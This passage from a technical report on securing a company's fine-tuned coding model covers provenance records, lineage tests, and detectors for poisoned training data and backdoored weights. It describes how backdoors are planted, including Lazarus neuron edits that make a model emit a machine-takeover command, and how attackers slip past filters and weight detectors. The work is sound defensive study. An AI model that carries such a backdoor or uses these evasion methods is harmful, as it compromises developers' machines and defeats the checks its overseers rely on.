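Tan and colleagues have published a four-page proposal with no measurements, so the gate's overhead is unknown. They plan to time the hashing, scanning and signature checks, and to count false positives on clean artefacts. Hashing is probably fast, judging by Kliukovkin's timings. Staff time may be a larger burden, because somebody has to deal with each quarantined artefact, and a gate that required a signed training record would quarantine most public models. Tan and colleagues also accept that scanning files cannot reliably reveal a subtle backdoor, and that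 a determined attacker may adapt to the gate.

### What bills of materials contain

The release claims go into a bill of materials in OWASP's CycloneDX format. The other main format is the Linux Foundation's SPDX. Both began as formats for ordinary software and now also cover AI models.

SPDX 3.0 has an AI profile with 20 fields and a Dataset profile with 18. The AI fields cover a model's version, design, training details and known limitations. The Dataset fields include where the data came from, how its owners processed it, and whether it contains sensitive information. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) reports that the working group considered 103 candidate fields but required only five in the AI profile and six in the Dataset profile. The group required so few because it wanted real projects to adopt the standard. As a result, a valid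 document can leave out most of the training details.

Publishers often leave out details of how a model was made. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used an OWASP tool to generate CycloneDX files for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. Every file had the required fields, but only 39% had anything in the data set field and 25% in the training settings field. Records are worse across Hugging Face as a whole. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1.92 million models, 29.6% with a tag naming a base model and 7.1% with a tag naming a data set.

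A completed field may also be wrong. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out in *modelDNA* that Hugging Face doesn't verify the base-model tag, and a tool that generates a bill of materials from the model page copies any mistake or lie.

Tarn Freight can do better for its own adapter because the launcher already has the hashes and versions. Erfan and colleagues describe a research tool, AIBoMGen, that works this way. It generates and signs the bill of materials during training, so nobody has to remember the details later.

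### Rebuilding the adapter

Some software projects go further and make their builds reproducible, so anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same file. Tarn Freight could check its training the way it can check its compression, by repeating the run on a second machine and comparing the two adapters' hashes.

Identical results are harder to get from training than from compression. LoRA starts with random numbers in the matrix A, and the program usually shuffles the examples. Recording the random seed takes care of both on the same system. Rounding is a more stubborn problem. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example,

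(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

because the format cannot store 16,777,217 and rounds it down. Real differences are usually tiny, but each training step builds on the last, so they can grow.

PyTorch has settings that force a fixed order but reduce speed, and its developers don't promise identical results on different hardware or software versions. Even the starting values may depend on the chip. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* found traces of models' initial values in their published weights and matched them to particular generations of NVIDIA GPUs. A team that wants matching hashes therefore needs the same type and number of GPUs, the same container image and the fixed-order settings.

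If the hashes differ, the team has to decide whether rounding or tampering is the cause, and there is no standard threshold for deciding. Rechecking individual steps partly avoids this problem because rounding differences have less time to grow. In *PoTS* (2025), an auditor checks each update to the weights against the previous checkpoint. In most of the models tested, this could detect poisoning once about 10% of the examples in a step were poisoned, or about three in a step of 32. An attacker who spread 100 poisoned examples evenly over 200,000 would rarely have more than one per step.

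As with compression, matching hashes don't rule out a backdoor that was already in the inputs. If both runs install the same hijacked package, both may produce the same poisoned adapter. Rebuilding mainly protects against tampering with a single run.

### Secure hardware

Some processors provide a trusted execution environment, an area of encrypted memory that even the server's administrators are not supposed to be able to read or change. When a job starts there, the hardware hashes the loaded software and signs the hash with a key protected by the chip. Anyone who knows the expected hash can check that the right program ran. Recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs have a similar mode, so the method can also cover training.

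Erfan and colleagues mention three research systems based on secure hardware. Atlas records a model's history using trusted execution environments and a public log. Laminator produces verifiable descriptions of a model's properties, and AICert ties the training settings and data hashes to the finished model. At Tarn Freight, such a system would make it much harder for an administrator to swap the training program or the data unnoticed, and the company wouldn't need to repeat the training to check.

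The hardware hashes the program but doesn't check whether it is safe. If the approved container image contains a hijacked package, the image's hash will still match the expected one. Physical access is another weakness. In 2025, researchers showed they could extract attestation keys from Intel server processors with equipment attached to the memory. If a company trains on its own machines, the people with physical access may be the insiders it is worried about.

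### Inferring lineage from weights

When records are missing, a team can compare two models' weights directly. Training from scratch starts from random weights, so two independently trained models have almost unrelated weights in the same positions. Fine-tuning changes the weights comparatively little. Cosine similarity, a common measure, is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir measured a similarity of 0.998 between a 4-bit copy of a Mistral model and its full-precision original, and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

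Somebody who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this simple comparison. The units inside a layer can be in any order as long as the matrices on both sides match, so shuffling them moves the weights around without changing the model's answers. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, avoid the problem by multiplying the matrices that lead into and out of those units:

M = W_out W_in

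If P is the matrix that shuffles the units, W_in becomes PW_in and W_out becomes W_outPᵀ. Since PᵀP is the identity matrix, M stays the same. Independently trained models also share a general pattern along the diagonal of M, so Thakur and Khoury subtract it:

R = M − (tr(M)/d)I

where tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal and d the number of rows. The lineage score is the average cosine similarity between the two models' R matrices. It works on merged LoRA adapters, which makes it relevant to a model like Tarn Freight's.

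*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes two statistical tests of whether two models had independent random starts. The first calculates the exact probability of a similarity at least as strong if they did, so a team can choose its false-positive rate in advance. However, shuffling a model's units defeats this test. The second resists shuffling because it first matches up the units of the two models, but it doesn't give exact probabilities.

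Cisco released a free tool called Model Provenance Kit in April 2026. It compares models' designs and, if those are inconclusive, combines five measurements of their weights. Cisco cites Composer 2, a coding model that Cursor built partly on the open-weight model Kimi 2.5, as an example of how complex model supply chains have become.

A test by Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, needs no access to the weights. It sends both models the same random prompts and measures how often they agree on the next token, the unit of text that a model writes:

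μ = (prompts with the same next token) / (all prompts)

The test compares the suspect model's agreement with its supposed parent to its agreement with a set of unrelated "control" models. If agreement with the supposed parent is significantly higher than with every control, the test classifies one model as derived from the other.

| Test | Needs | Tried on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, first test | Weights | 210 pairs of models | Found all 69 related pairs |
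| Thakur and Khoury | Weights | 45 pairs of small models | Scored every related pair above every unrelated one |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | A sample of the weights | 120 pairs | No false positives; found the right parent for 13 of 13 models |
| Cisco | Weights | 111 pairs | 4 errors |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers to prompts | Over 600 models | 5–10% of positive verdicts wrong; missed 10–20% of derived models |

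Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that Cisco's tool was 96.4% accurate. All four errors involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers or rebuilding its vocabulary.

These results are good, but most of the benchmarks are small and include few models whose origin the makers tried to hide. Most of the scores also work equally well in both directions, so they can show that two models are related but not which came first. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool can sometimes identify which models were combined in a merge, and it recovered the proportions of one merge to within 0.011 of the published values. None of the tests can establish which data a model was trained on.

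Lineage tests are also poor at detecting a doctored base model. If someone edits a few neurons in Qwen 3.6 27B and publishes the result, a lineage test will correctly identify the copy as a descendant of Qwen. Tarn Freight should use hashes to check that it has the exact original, and use lineage tests only for merged or compressed models whose hashes match nothing on record.

### Cisco's study of Nemotron and Qwen

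In August 2026, Cisco and the company VAIL tested whether a model's ancestry stays detectable after another company trains it further and releases it under a new name. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied NVIDIA's Nemotron family, which includes several coding models. Some started from Alibaba's Qwen, others from Meta's Llama, and the rest from NVIDIA's own models. NVIDIA had already published these origins, so the study didn't uncover any secret ancestry.

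For each Nemotron model, Cisco's tool found the 15 most similar models in a catalogue of 184. VAIL compared models' outputs instead of their weights and looked at the 100 most similar models in a catalogue of 1,159.

| Nemotron models based on | Share of Qwen among similar models, Cisco | Share of Qwen among similar models, VAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own models | 11.9% | 20.4% |
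| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods ranked the three groups in the expected order. VAIL's higher figure for NVIDIA's own models may reflect training on text that Qwen generated, which would make the answers more alike without shared weights. Chang and colleagues couldn't separate this from other explanations.

These differences are group averages, and they are too small to show where any single model came from. Some of the Qwen-based models had no Qwen models among their 100 nearest neighbours in VAIL's catalogue. Cisco treats a match as a reason to investigate further, which seems right.

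### When the vendor trains and hosts the model

A customer who fine-tunes a closed model can't hash the weights or repeat the training. *vTune* describes a way to check that the vendor at least used the customer's data. The customer adds some examples to the data that teach the model a harmless backdoor, in which a secret trigger produces an unusual reply. After training, the customer sends the trigger and checks whether the model gives that reply.

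A statistical test then rules out luck. In a simplified version, the customer makes up 10 triggers and gives each a reply chosen at random from a million possible phrases. A model that never saw the examples has at most a one-in-a-million chance, q, of matching any given reply. The probability of at least k matches in n attempts is therefore no more than

p = Σ C(n, i) qⁱ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

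where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i attempts out of n. For eight matches in 10 attempts, p is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁴⁷. The actual experiments reached values around 10⁻⁴⁵ with no more than 10 queries. They needed as few as 1,600 extra tokens of training data, typically cost $1 to $3, and preserved the models' scores on ordinary tests. The customer has to keep the triggers secret, since a dishonest vendor who recognised the marker examples could train on those alone.

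A successful test shows that the marker examples influenced the model, but not that the vendor used the rest of the data, started from the promised base model or added nothing of its own. The test by Nikolić and colleagues could provide some evidence about the base model if the customer can query that model separately. The test needs suitable controls, preferably other coding models. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of its positive verdicts were correct on the more varied of its two benchmarks. Nikolić and colleagues didn't design it to work against a vendor who deliberately disguises the model.

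Vendors could offer stronger evidence by training on secure hardware and giving customers the signed record. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a vendor prove cryptographically that it followed the agreed training procedure on the agreed data without revealing its weights. Until commercial services commonly include such proofs, customers mostly depend on the vendor's word and the contract. Cisco advises asking vendors, before deployment, which base checkpoint and major data sets they used and who can change the model after release. The question about later changes matters even if the original training was honest, because the vendor can still replace the model. Repeating the vTune queries periodically would reveal a replacement that was not trained on the customer's data, but probably not a small edit to the original fine-tuned model.

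## Can poisoned examples be found before training?

Tarn Freight's signed training record shows which examples went into the adapter, but not whether any were poisoned. Filters are fairly good at finding poisoned examples if the attacker inserted something odd, such as a rare word or a line of code that never runs. They miss most poisoned examples that look like ordinary code, and every filter flags some clean code by mistake. The team should therefore first restrict what enters the training set, then filter what gets in.

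### Choosing which code to train on

Banerjee and Aarne recommend combining filters with records of which data a company used and where it came from. A company that trains on its own code has an advantage here, because its version history shows who wrote each line and who approved it. Tarn Freight's export script could use that history to enforce rules like these:

| Rule | What it keeps out | What still gets through |
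|---|---|---|
| Use only listed repositories | Abandoned and experimental code | Poison in a listed repository |
| Use only the main branch, where a second person must approve each change | Code that nobody reviewed | Poison that the reviewer missed |
| Require signed commits | Changes made under a colleague's name | Changes by an insider or with a stolen key |
| Skip copied-in libraries | Most code by outsiders | Snippets pasted into the company's own files |
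| Skip machine-generated code | Output of build tools and AI models | AI-written code that nobody labelled |
| Skip comments and tests | Triggers in comments, poison in test folders | Triggers in the code itself |
| Save one hashed snapshot | Changes made after the scan | Poison already in the snapshot |

Signed commits matter because Git, the usual version-control program, lets developers enter any name as the author of a change. The snapshot matters because the team must train on exactly the data it scanned. If the training job exported the code again, someone could commit poisoned examples between the scan and the export. The data hash in the training record should match the one in the scan report.

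The rule on machine-generated code is the hardest to apply because code from AI assistants usually has no label, whereas files from build tools often have a standard header. Banerjee and Aarne cite large technology companies that say AI writes 25–30% of new code. The share is probably higher now, so excluding all AI-written code could remove much of a team's recent work from the training data. At a minimum, Tarn Freight should exclude any code it can identify as written by its own assistant, because a backdoored model's output could otherwise end up in its successor's training data.

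Leaving comments and tests out of training data is common for other reasons. Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, removed inline comments and every function with "test" in its name to simplify training. The same step would remove the comment triggers that worked so well in the July 2026 adapter experiments, but the model wouldn't learn how the company writes comments and tests.

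### Scanning for vulnerable code

Static analysis tools can flag training examples that contain a known weakness, such as a database query built from unchecked user input. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested one such tool, Semgrep, on 1,200 Python examples. The poisoned examples had no trigger and replaced secure solutions with vulnerable ones that did the same job. When 60 examples were poisoned, Semgrep found 35 of them and wrongly flagged 80 clean ones.

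On clean data it flagged 91 of the 1,200 examples, or 7.6%. At that rate, it would flag about 15,000 of 200,000 examples at Tarn Freight. If 20 were poisoned, perhaps a dozen would be among the 15,000, and nobody would find them by hand. Dropping every flagged example automatically makes more sense, because each false positive then removes only one training example and takes no staff time.

Static analysis can find poisoned code only if the code contains a weakness that the tool has a rule for. Tran and colleagues selected their vulnerable code with the static analysis tool CodeQL, so a CodeQL scan would have found it, but in their scenario only the attacker sees the training data. A missing permission check in "customs-payments" is harder to detect because general rules don't specify where the company requires one. No tool comes with rules for Tarn Freight's routing language.

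Some poison contains no vulnerability. *Train in Vain* (2026) describes changes to code that preserve what it does but spoil it as training data for anyone who uses it without permission. CodeQL raised the same alerts on the clean and poisoned versions, at a rate of 4.3%. A model trained to recognise the poison didn't help, because settings that caught more of it also flagged all the clean code.

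### Insecure code without an attacker

Static analysis has worked better against accidental contamination, in which a model learns to suggest insecure code because it was trained on a company's insecure old code.

Improta and colleagues fine-tuned a small coding model on 4.4 million public Python functions and had it write 551,000 new ones. Semgrep found quality problems in 5.85% of the new functions. The researchers then removed about 6% of the training data (about 220,000 flagged functions and 37,000 with syntax errors) and trained the model again. The share of generated functions with quality problems fell to 2.16%, and the code was about as correct as before.

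Most of the rules (582 of 686) concerned security, but "quality problems" also included poor style and slow code, so the improvement in security alone may differ. Semgrep was used both to clean the data and to evaluate the results, so weaknesses it couldn't detect were neither removed nor counted.

Clean data can produce something like a backdoor. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, searched normally trained code models for words that reliably changed their answers. They found these "natural backdoors" across 44 combinations of model, task and target answer, though they were weaker than planted ones. One cause was bias in the data. Suppose Tarn Freight's oldest functions all have names starting with "tf_" and were written before the company had permission checks. The model might learn to leave out the check whenever it sees "tf_". Filtering the data before training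 did not reliably prevent natural backdoors, and making the trained model unlearn the ones found worked better.

Fine-tuning on insecure code can also make a model behave harmfully on subjects unrelated to programming, according to *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025), which is cited in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026). This is another reason to filter out insecure code, although a small amount of careless code among mostly sound code might not have this effect.

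### Looking for outliers inside a model

Two older detectors, both developed for other kinds of data, examine how a model represents each training example internally. They require a model trained on the suspect data, so a team would have to train a trial model first, probably a small one.

The first detector, spectral signatures, assumes that a shared trigger shifts all the poisoned examples in the same direction:

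1. Run each example through the trial model and record its representation, a long list of numbers rᵢ.
2. Subtract the average representation r̄ from each one.
3. Find the direction v in which the examples vary most.
4. Give each example the score sᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)² and remove those with the highest scores.

The second, activation clustering, records the activity in the model's last hidden layer, compresses it to a few dimensions and sorts the examples into two groups. It treats one group, usually the smaller, as poisoned.

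Neither spectral signatures nor activation clustering worked well on Improta's data, where the poisoned examples had no trigger in common. With 5% of the data poisoned, spectral signatures did best on a model called CodeT5+, where it found only 28% of the poisoned examples, and 86% of the examples it flagged were clean. One version of activation clustering flagged 61% of a completely clean data set. The models were small and the data set was tiny, so these rates may not apply to a company's code.

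### Looking for unnatural code

Programmers tend to write repetitive code, so even a simple statistical model can often guess the next word. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, use this to find inserted triggers. Their detector, KillBadCode, works as follows:

1. Train a simple model on about 2,000 clean snippets to predict each token from the three before it.
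2. Measure how surprising each suspect example s is to this model. For n tokens t₁ to tₙ, the average surprise is H(s) = −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | tᵢ₋₃, tᵢ₋₂, tᵢ₋₁).
3. Delete one token at a time and measure again. If the surprise falls, record by how much.
4. Add up these falls for each distinct token across the whole data set.
5. Treat the ten tokens with the highest totals as possible triggers and remove every example that contains one.

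The fourth step prevents many false alarms. In one snippet, the harmless token "hex" looked more suspicious than the real trigger, "rb", but across all the snippets "rb" had a much higher total.

Sun and colleagues tested five kinds of poisoning on four tasks, including finding defects and repairing bugs. The training sets had 21,854 to 251,820 examples in C, Java or Python, with 1% of them poisoned. The table gives the range of averages across the four tasks.

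| Detector | Poisoned examples found | Clean examples wrongly flagged | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 1–26% | 3–13% | 36 minutes to 25 hours |
| Activation clustering | 17–55% | 26–34% | 37 minutes to 25 hours |
| KillBadCode | 100% | 2–10% | 5 to 43 minutes |

The running times include training the models that the detectors need. In the worst single case, where the attacker renamed variables, KillBadCode wrongly flagged 23% of the clean examples. Removing the flagged examples hardly affected the final models' performance on ordinary inputs. Larger language models made worse detectors. When Code Llama replaced the simple model in one test, it flagged 93% of the clean examples, probably because it uses so much context that one odd token barely lowers the probability it assigns to the code.

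These results are impressive, but some of the test conditions might not hold at Tarn Freight. In every test, at least 1% of the data was poisoned. Twenty poisoned examples in 200,000 would be 0.01%, and the trigger's total could easily be lost among those of ordinary rare words. The detector also always picks ten tokens, so it removes examples even from clean data, and a team can't use it to find out whether an attack has taken place.

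The team would also need 2,000 clean snippets in its routing language, which resembles no public code. Checking them by hand at one a minute would take about a week. Detection also depends heavily on how the program splits code into tokens. In one task, the share of poisoned examples found fell from 100% to 8% with a different tokenizer. Before relying on the detector, the team should plant harmless test triggers in a copy of its data and check whether it finds them.

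KillBadCode isn't designed to find triggers in comments, which is another reason to strip comments. It would probably also miss the backdoor in "customs-payments", because the trigger there is the repository's name and the poisoned code is missing a line rather than containing an odd one.

### Triggers made from ordinary code

An attacker who knows about these detectors can avoid inserting anything. In *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) made triggers by rewriting common code in a rarer form that does the same thing, such as turning a normal counting loop into an endless loop with an exit condition inside. With 5% of the data poisoned, the attack success rate was above 93% on all four tasks in their main test.

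They then tried four detectors, including spectral signatures and activation clustering, on two larger models. On average, the detectors found 18% and 21% of the examples with rewritten code, compared with 52–66% of those with inserted triggers. Ye and colleagues did not test KillBadCode, which might do poorly because it scores individual tokens and a rewritten loop consists of very common ones.

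People also had trouble finding poisoned examples. Two groups of ten participants with computer science backgrounds looked for them and decided by majority vote. The groups found 92% and 100% of the examples with inserted dead code, but only 42% and 50% of those with rewritten code. The participants knew that some of the code was poisoned, so a colleague doing a routine code review without that warning would probably notice less.

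Converting all the training code to one style can remove such a trigger, but only if the conversion changes the feature that the trigger uses. When Ye and colleagues converted the loops to a form other than the trigger's, the attack success rate fell from 89% to 7%. Standardising an unrelated feature left it at 89%, and standardising on the trigger's own form raised it to 99%. Language models that rewrote the code in a standard style removed 48% to 77% of the rewritten triggers, depending on the model.

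Ye and colleagues also suggest looking for anomalies in who submitted the code. This check suits a company's own code better than a public data set. If one developer added 50 endless loops to a test folder in a week, the version history would show it, even though each loop looks harmless alone. The smallest share Ye and colleagues tried was 1% of the data. At Tarn Freight that would be 2,000 examples, which would be hard to hide from such a check. But 1% gave attack success rates above 90% on two of the four tasks, so a smaller number might work too.

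### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues argue that defenders cannot rely on filtering, even when they know exactly how the attack works. They told a "teacher" model to favour something, such as the United Kingdom, while giving short answers to 52,000 everyday requests. They then removed every answer that mentioned the country or seemed to praise it. Other models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour the United Kingdom, even when they were made by a different company from the teacher.

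The attack still worked against all 11 data-level defences tested. These included a language model that was told the target and the method, outlier detectors such as spectral signatures, and paraphrasing every answer. None of the word-frequency or language-model filters found more than 6% of the poisoned examples, and they flagged clean examples about as often. Two of these filters had caught every poisoned example in a data set with an ordinary inserted trigger. GPT-4.1 still named the United Kingdom as its favourite in 56% of answers after the data was filtered by the language model that was told the target and the method, and in 44% after the answers were paraphrased.

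However, the conditions strongly favoured the attacker. A model wrote all the training answers, and normally every one was poisoned, though only half were in a version with a trigger. The attack's strength depended on the poisoned share of the data, so a developer with 20 bad functions could not use it, unlike the attacks that needed only a fixed number of examples. Draganov and colleagues planted opinions and didn't test whether the method could make a model write vulnerable code.

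The result therefore matters more to a team that trains on another model's output than to one that trains on code its own developers wrote. If Tarn Freight bought a set of model-written coding exercises, for instance, reading or filtering them might reveal nothing, so it would have to trust whoever ran the model. Draganov and colleagues recommend also testing the finished model's behaviour and examining its internals.

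## Can a backdoor be found by examining the weights?

Poisoned training examples do harm only by changing the model's weights, so a team that holds the weights can search them for signs of a backdoor without knowing the trigger. In published tests, some of these detectors found every backdoor, while others found none. Most did well only on backdoors similar to those used to calibrate them. Comparing a model with the base it was fine-tuned from gives clearer evidence, provided the team knows for certain which base that was.

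### Twenty numbers from an adapter

An adapter is easier to examine than a whole model because its file contains only the changes that training made. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a backdoor is a simple rule linking one cue to one response. Learning such a rule should change the weights strongly in one direction, while learning an ordinary task spreads the change over many directions.

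An adapter's correction BA, with rank r, is a sum of r separate changes. Its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ give the strength of each change, and dividing each value by their total gives the shares p₁ to pᵣ. The detector calculates five statistics:

- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the overall size of the correction, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries
- the concentration, p₁
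- the entropy, H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, which is low when a few changes dominate
- the kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are extreme compared with the rest

For example, four singular values of 1, 1, 1 and 1 give a concentration of 0.25 and an entropy of 1.39. Values of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give a concentration of 0.70 and an entropy of 0.94, which looks more like a backdoor.

The detector does this for four matrices in one layer's attention mechanism, the part that lets the model draw on earlier text. That makes 20 numbers per adapter. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

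s = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where x is the list of 20 numbers, each rescaled to a common range, and w and b are values fitted to adapters already known to be clean or poisoned. The detector flags an adapter if s is above a threshold.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built a separate detector for each of three model families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma), using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per detector. They tested each detector on 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned adapters, and all three classified every adapter correctly.

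### Why a perfect score may not carry over

The poisoned test adapters closely resembled the ones used for calibration, with the same two triggers (a rare token and the phrase "Important update:") and the same share of poisoned data, 1% to 5%. At Tarn Freight, 20 bad examples would make up only 0.01% of the data. None of the clean test adapters had been trained on code. Although none of the 50 clean adapters raised a false alarm, the true false-positive rate for a model family could still be as high as about 6%.

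Poisoning less of the data also leaves a fainter trace in the weights. In a further test on Llama adapters, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues checked whether the attacker's chosen output, the word "HACKED", was among the 20 tokens that the strongest weight change favoured most. With 5% of the data poisoned, it ranked about fifth on average. With 1% poisoned, it was usually missing from the list.

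The most informative statistic also differed between families: kurtosis for Llama, concentration for Qwen and entropy for Gemma. But in May 2026 experiments on adapters for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, most measures of concentration did little better than guessing. Instead, the size of the correction varied more from matrix to matrix in all 30 poisoned adapters than in any of the four clean ones, even though some had learned their backdoor from as few as 15 examples. However, the lowest poisoned score was only about 1% above the highest clean one, and the detector needed recalibrating for each base model.

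Recalibration takes a lot of computing time when the base model is large. Tarn Freight's training run takes a weekend, so training 500 calibration adapters would take its servers about three years of continuous running. The team could train fewer adapters or use less data, but it would then know less about how the detector behaves on its real adapters. Security companies are also working on detection, and CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) announces a two-stage method for finding backdoors in LoRA models before deployment. A customer should ask any vendor of such a tool for its false-positive rate on coding adapters for the same base model.

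### An attack that a weight detector missed

PEFTGuard, a detector from 2025, feeds an adapter's weights to a trained classifier without first reducing them to a few statistics. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested it against the paper's own attack, CBA. The attacker takes somebody else's clean adapter, trains a heavily poisoned version and blends the two, favouring the clean weights where they matter most for the adapter's normal task. In tests on four adapters, PEFTGuard classified both the clean and poisoned versions of all four as clean.

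Chen and colleagues think this happened partly because blending leaves no separate trace of the backdoor in the weights. Poor calibration could also explain the result, since a detector that labelled every adapter clean would get the same scores. Either way, a defender relying on PEFTGuard would have accepted every one of these backdoored adapters.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did not test their detector against an attacker who knew how it worked. They suggest such an attacker could spread the malicious change over more directions, though this might weaken the backdoor.

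### Lazarus needs fewer than ten neurons

Attackers can plant a backdoor by editing a model's weights directly, without an adapter or poisoned training data. For a while this threat seemed to be fading. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues tested BadEdit, an older editing method, on three recent models with 1 to 4 billion weights. Its attack success rate ranged from 0% to 40%, compared with the near-perfect results originally reported on GPT-2.

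Lazarus, Microsoft's neuron-editing technique, works much better on recent models. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lazare, veni foras* that large models contain many dormant neurons, which can be switched off with hardly any effect on the output. Lazarus rewrites a few of them in the last layer. These edited neurons stay nearly inactive until the trigger appears, and then each one adds a token of a fixed command. Even a short command can take over a developer's machine by downloading and running a longer program.

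| Model | Edited neurons | Examples used to fit the edit | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

Qwen 3.6 27B is Tarn Freight's base model. The rates measure how often the model predicted the complete command in recorded agent sessions, which is easier than producing it unaided. But the rate was still about 99% when the Nemotron model wrote its own responses.

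Ordinary tests would probably not have revealed the edit. On a benchmark of 88 command-line tasks, the original Qwen model solved 41 and two edited versions solved 37 each. With one attempt per task, a difference of four could easily be due to chance. In the recorded sessions, the command never appeared without the trigger.

### A detector built around five features

The edit leaves marks in the weights. Each neuron has "gate" and "up" weights that determine how strongly it responds to an input, and "down" weights that determine what it adds to the output. Zeng and colleagues derived three features from the way Lazarus works, and measured them on the neuron with the largest down weights in the last layer:

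- how closely its gate and up weights point in the same direction
- how closely its down weights point towards a single token
- how unusually large its down weights are

Two more tests, which came from an AI model's analysis of edited checkpoints, scan every neuron in that layer. One adds the logarithms of the sizes of each neuron's three sets of weights and flags unusually high or low totals. The other ranks the neurons by each size separately and flags any neuron near the top or bottom of all three rankings.

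A logistic regression combines the features. The researchers used 114 edited and 103 clean checkpoints, and kept 35 of the edited and 31 of the clean for testing.

| Features | Edited checkpoints caught | Clean checkpoints wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Derived from the attack | 80.0% | 9.7% |
| Suggested by the AI model | 91.4% | 32.3% |
| All five | 91.4% | 9.7% |

The detector doesn't need a copy of the original model, which is useful for a checkpoint of unknown origin. But its 9.7% false-positive rate comes from wrongly flagging three of only 31 clean checkpoints, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%. All the edited checkpoints were variants of the same three base models, so the detector had already seen similar edits to those models before it was tested.

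An attacker could also move the edit to a layer this detector doesn't examine, or spread it over more neurons so that each stands out less. Zeng and colleagues prove that if the edit is strong enough and uses exactly one neuron per token of the command, every edited neuron must have a certain minimum size. With more neurons, they prove only a smaller minimum, and only for the largest neuron. In a separate experiment they spread an edit over 60 neurons, but the detector's test set contained no such edit.

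### AI models as auditors

Zeng and colleagues also had two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, audit all 217 checkpoints one at a time. Each audit could last up to two hours. The auditor could analyse the weights and run the checkpoint, but it had no original model for comparison and no information about the attack.

| Auditor | Checkpoints | Called edited | Called clean | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
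| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 73% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 56% | 41% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2% | 93% | 5% |

GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged only one clean checkpoint as edited, so a team should take its flags seriously. But it never labelled a checkpoint clean, so requiring its approval would block every model. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 143 checkpoints clean, but 47 of them were edited. That share would be much lower in practice, where edited models are presumably rare, but Opus 5.5 would still miss about four in ten edited models.

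An earlier trial with Claude Opus 5 shows that such audits can easily mislead. The auditor found all seven edited neurons and recovered the hidden output, but the instructions happened to name one of those neurons as an example. In a second session, the auditor examined the unedited model and mistook a common, harmless pattern of activity for tampering.

### Comparison with the original base

A detector that examines only one checkpoint must distinguish neurons that were tampered with from neurons that are unusual for other reasons. A team that has the original model can check whether an unusual neuron has changed. Zeng and colleagues recommend this comparison to model hubs and vendors. They point out that fine-tuning and compression change most weights slightly, while a Lazarus edit changes a few neurons a lot. They did not measure how many edits the comparison would catch.

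For an unmodified download, comparing hashes is enough. Tarn Freight's merged model is meant to differ from its base, but the team knows exactly how. For each matrix, it can calculate

D = W_merged − W_base − (α/r)BA

and D should be zero apart from rounding. If an insider had edited six neurons after the merge, D would contain large values in the rows or columns belonging to those neurons.

Some of these checks work even without the adapter file. If the adapter has rank 16, the difference between each merged matrix and its base matrix should have no more than 16 singular values larger than rounding error. Editing six neurons could raise that number to 22. Matrices the adapter wasn't supposed to change should be the same as in the base model.

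The compressed model needs a looser comparison. In the simple rounding scheme described earlier, with scale s, no weight should move by more than s/2, so a larger change needs an explanation. The attack in *Mind the Gap* would still pass this check because it hides in the rounding itself.

A reference model helps AI auditors too. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) reports an earlier experiment on fine-tuned versions of a small model. An AI model given a backdoored and a clean version together picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs, but it flagged only two of the 17 backdoored versions when it judged each model alone.

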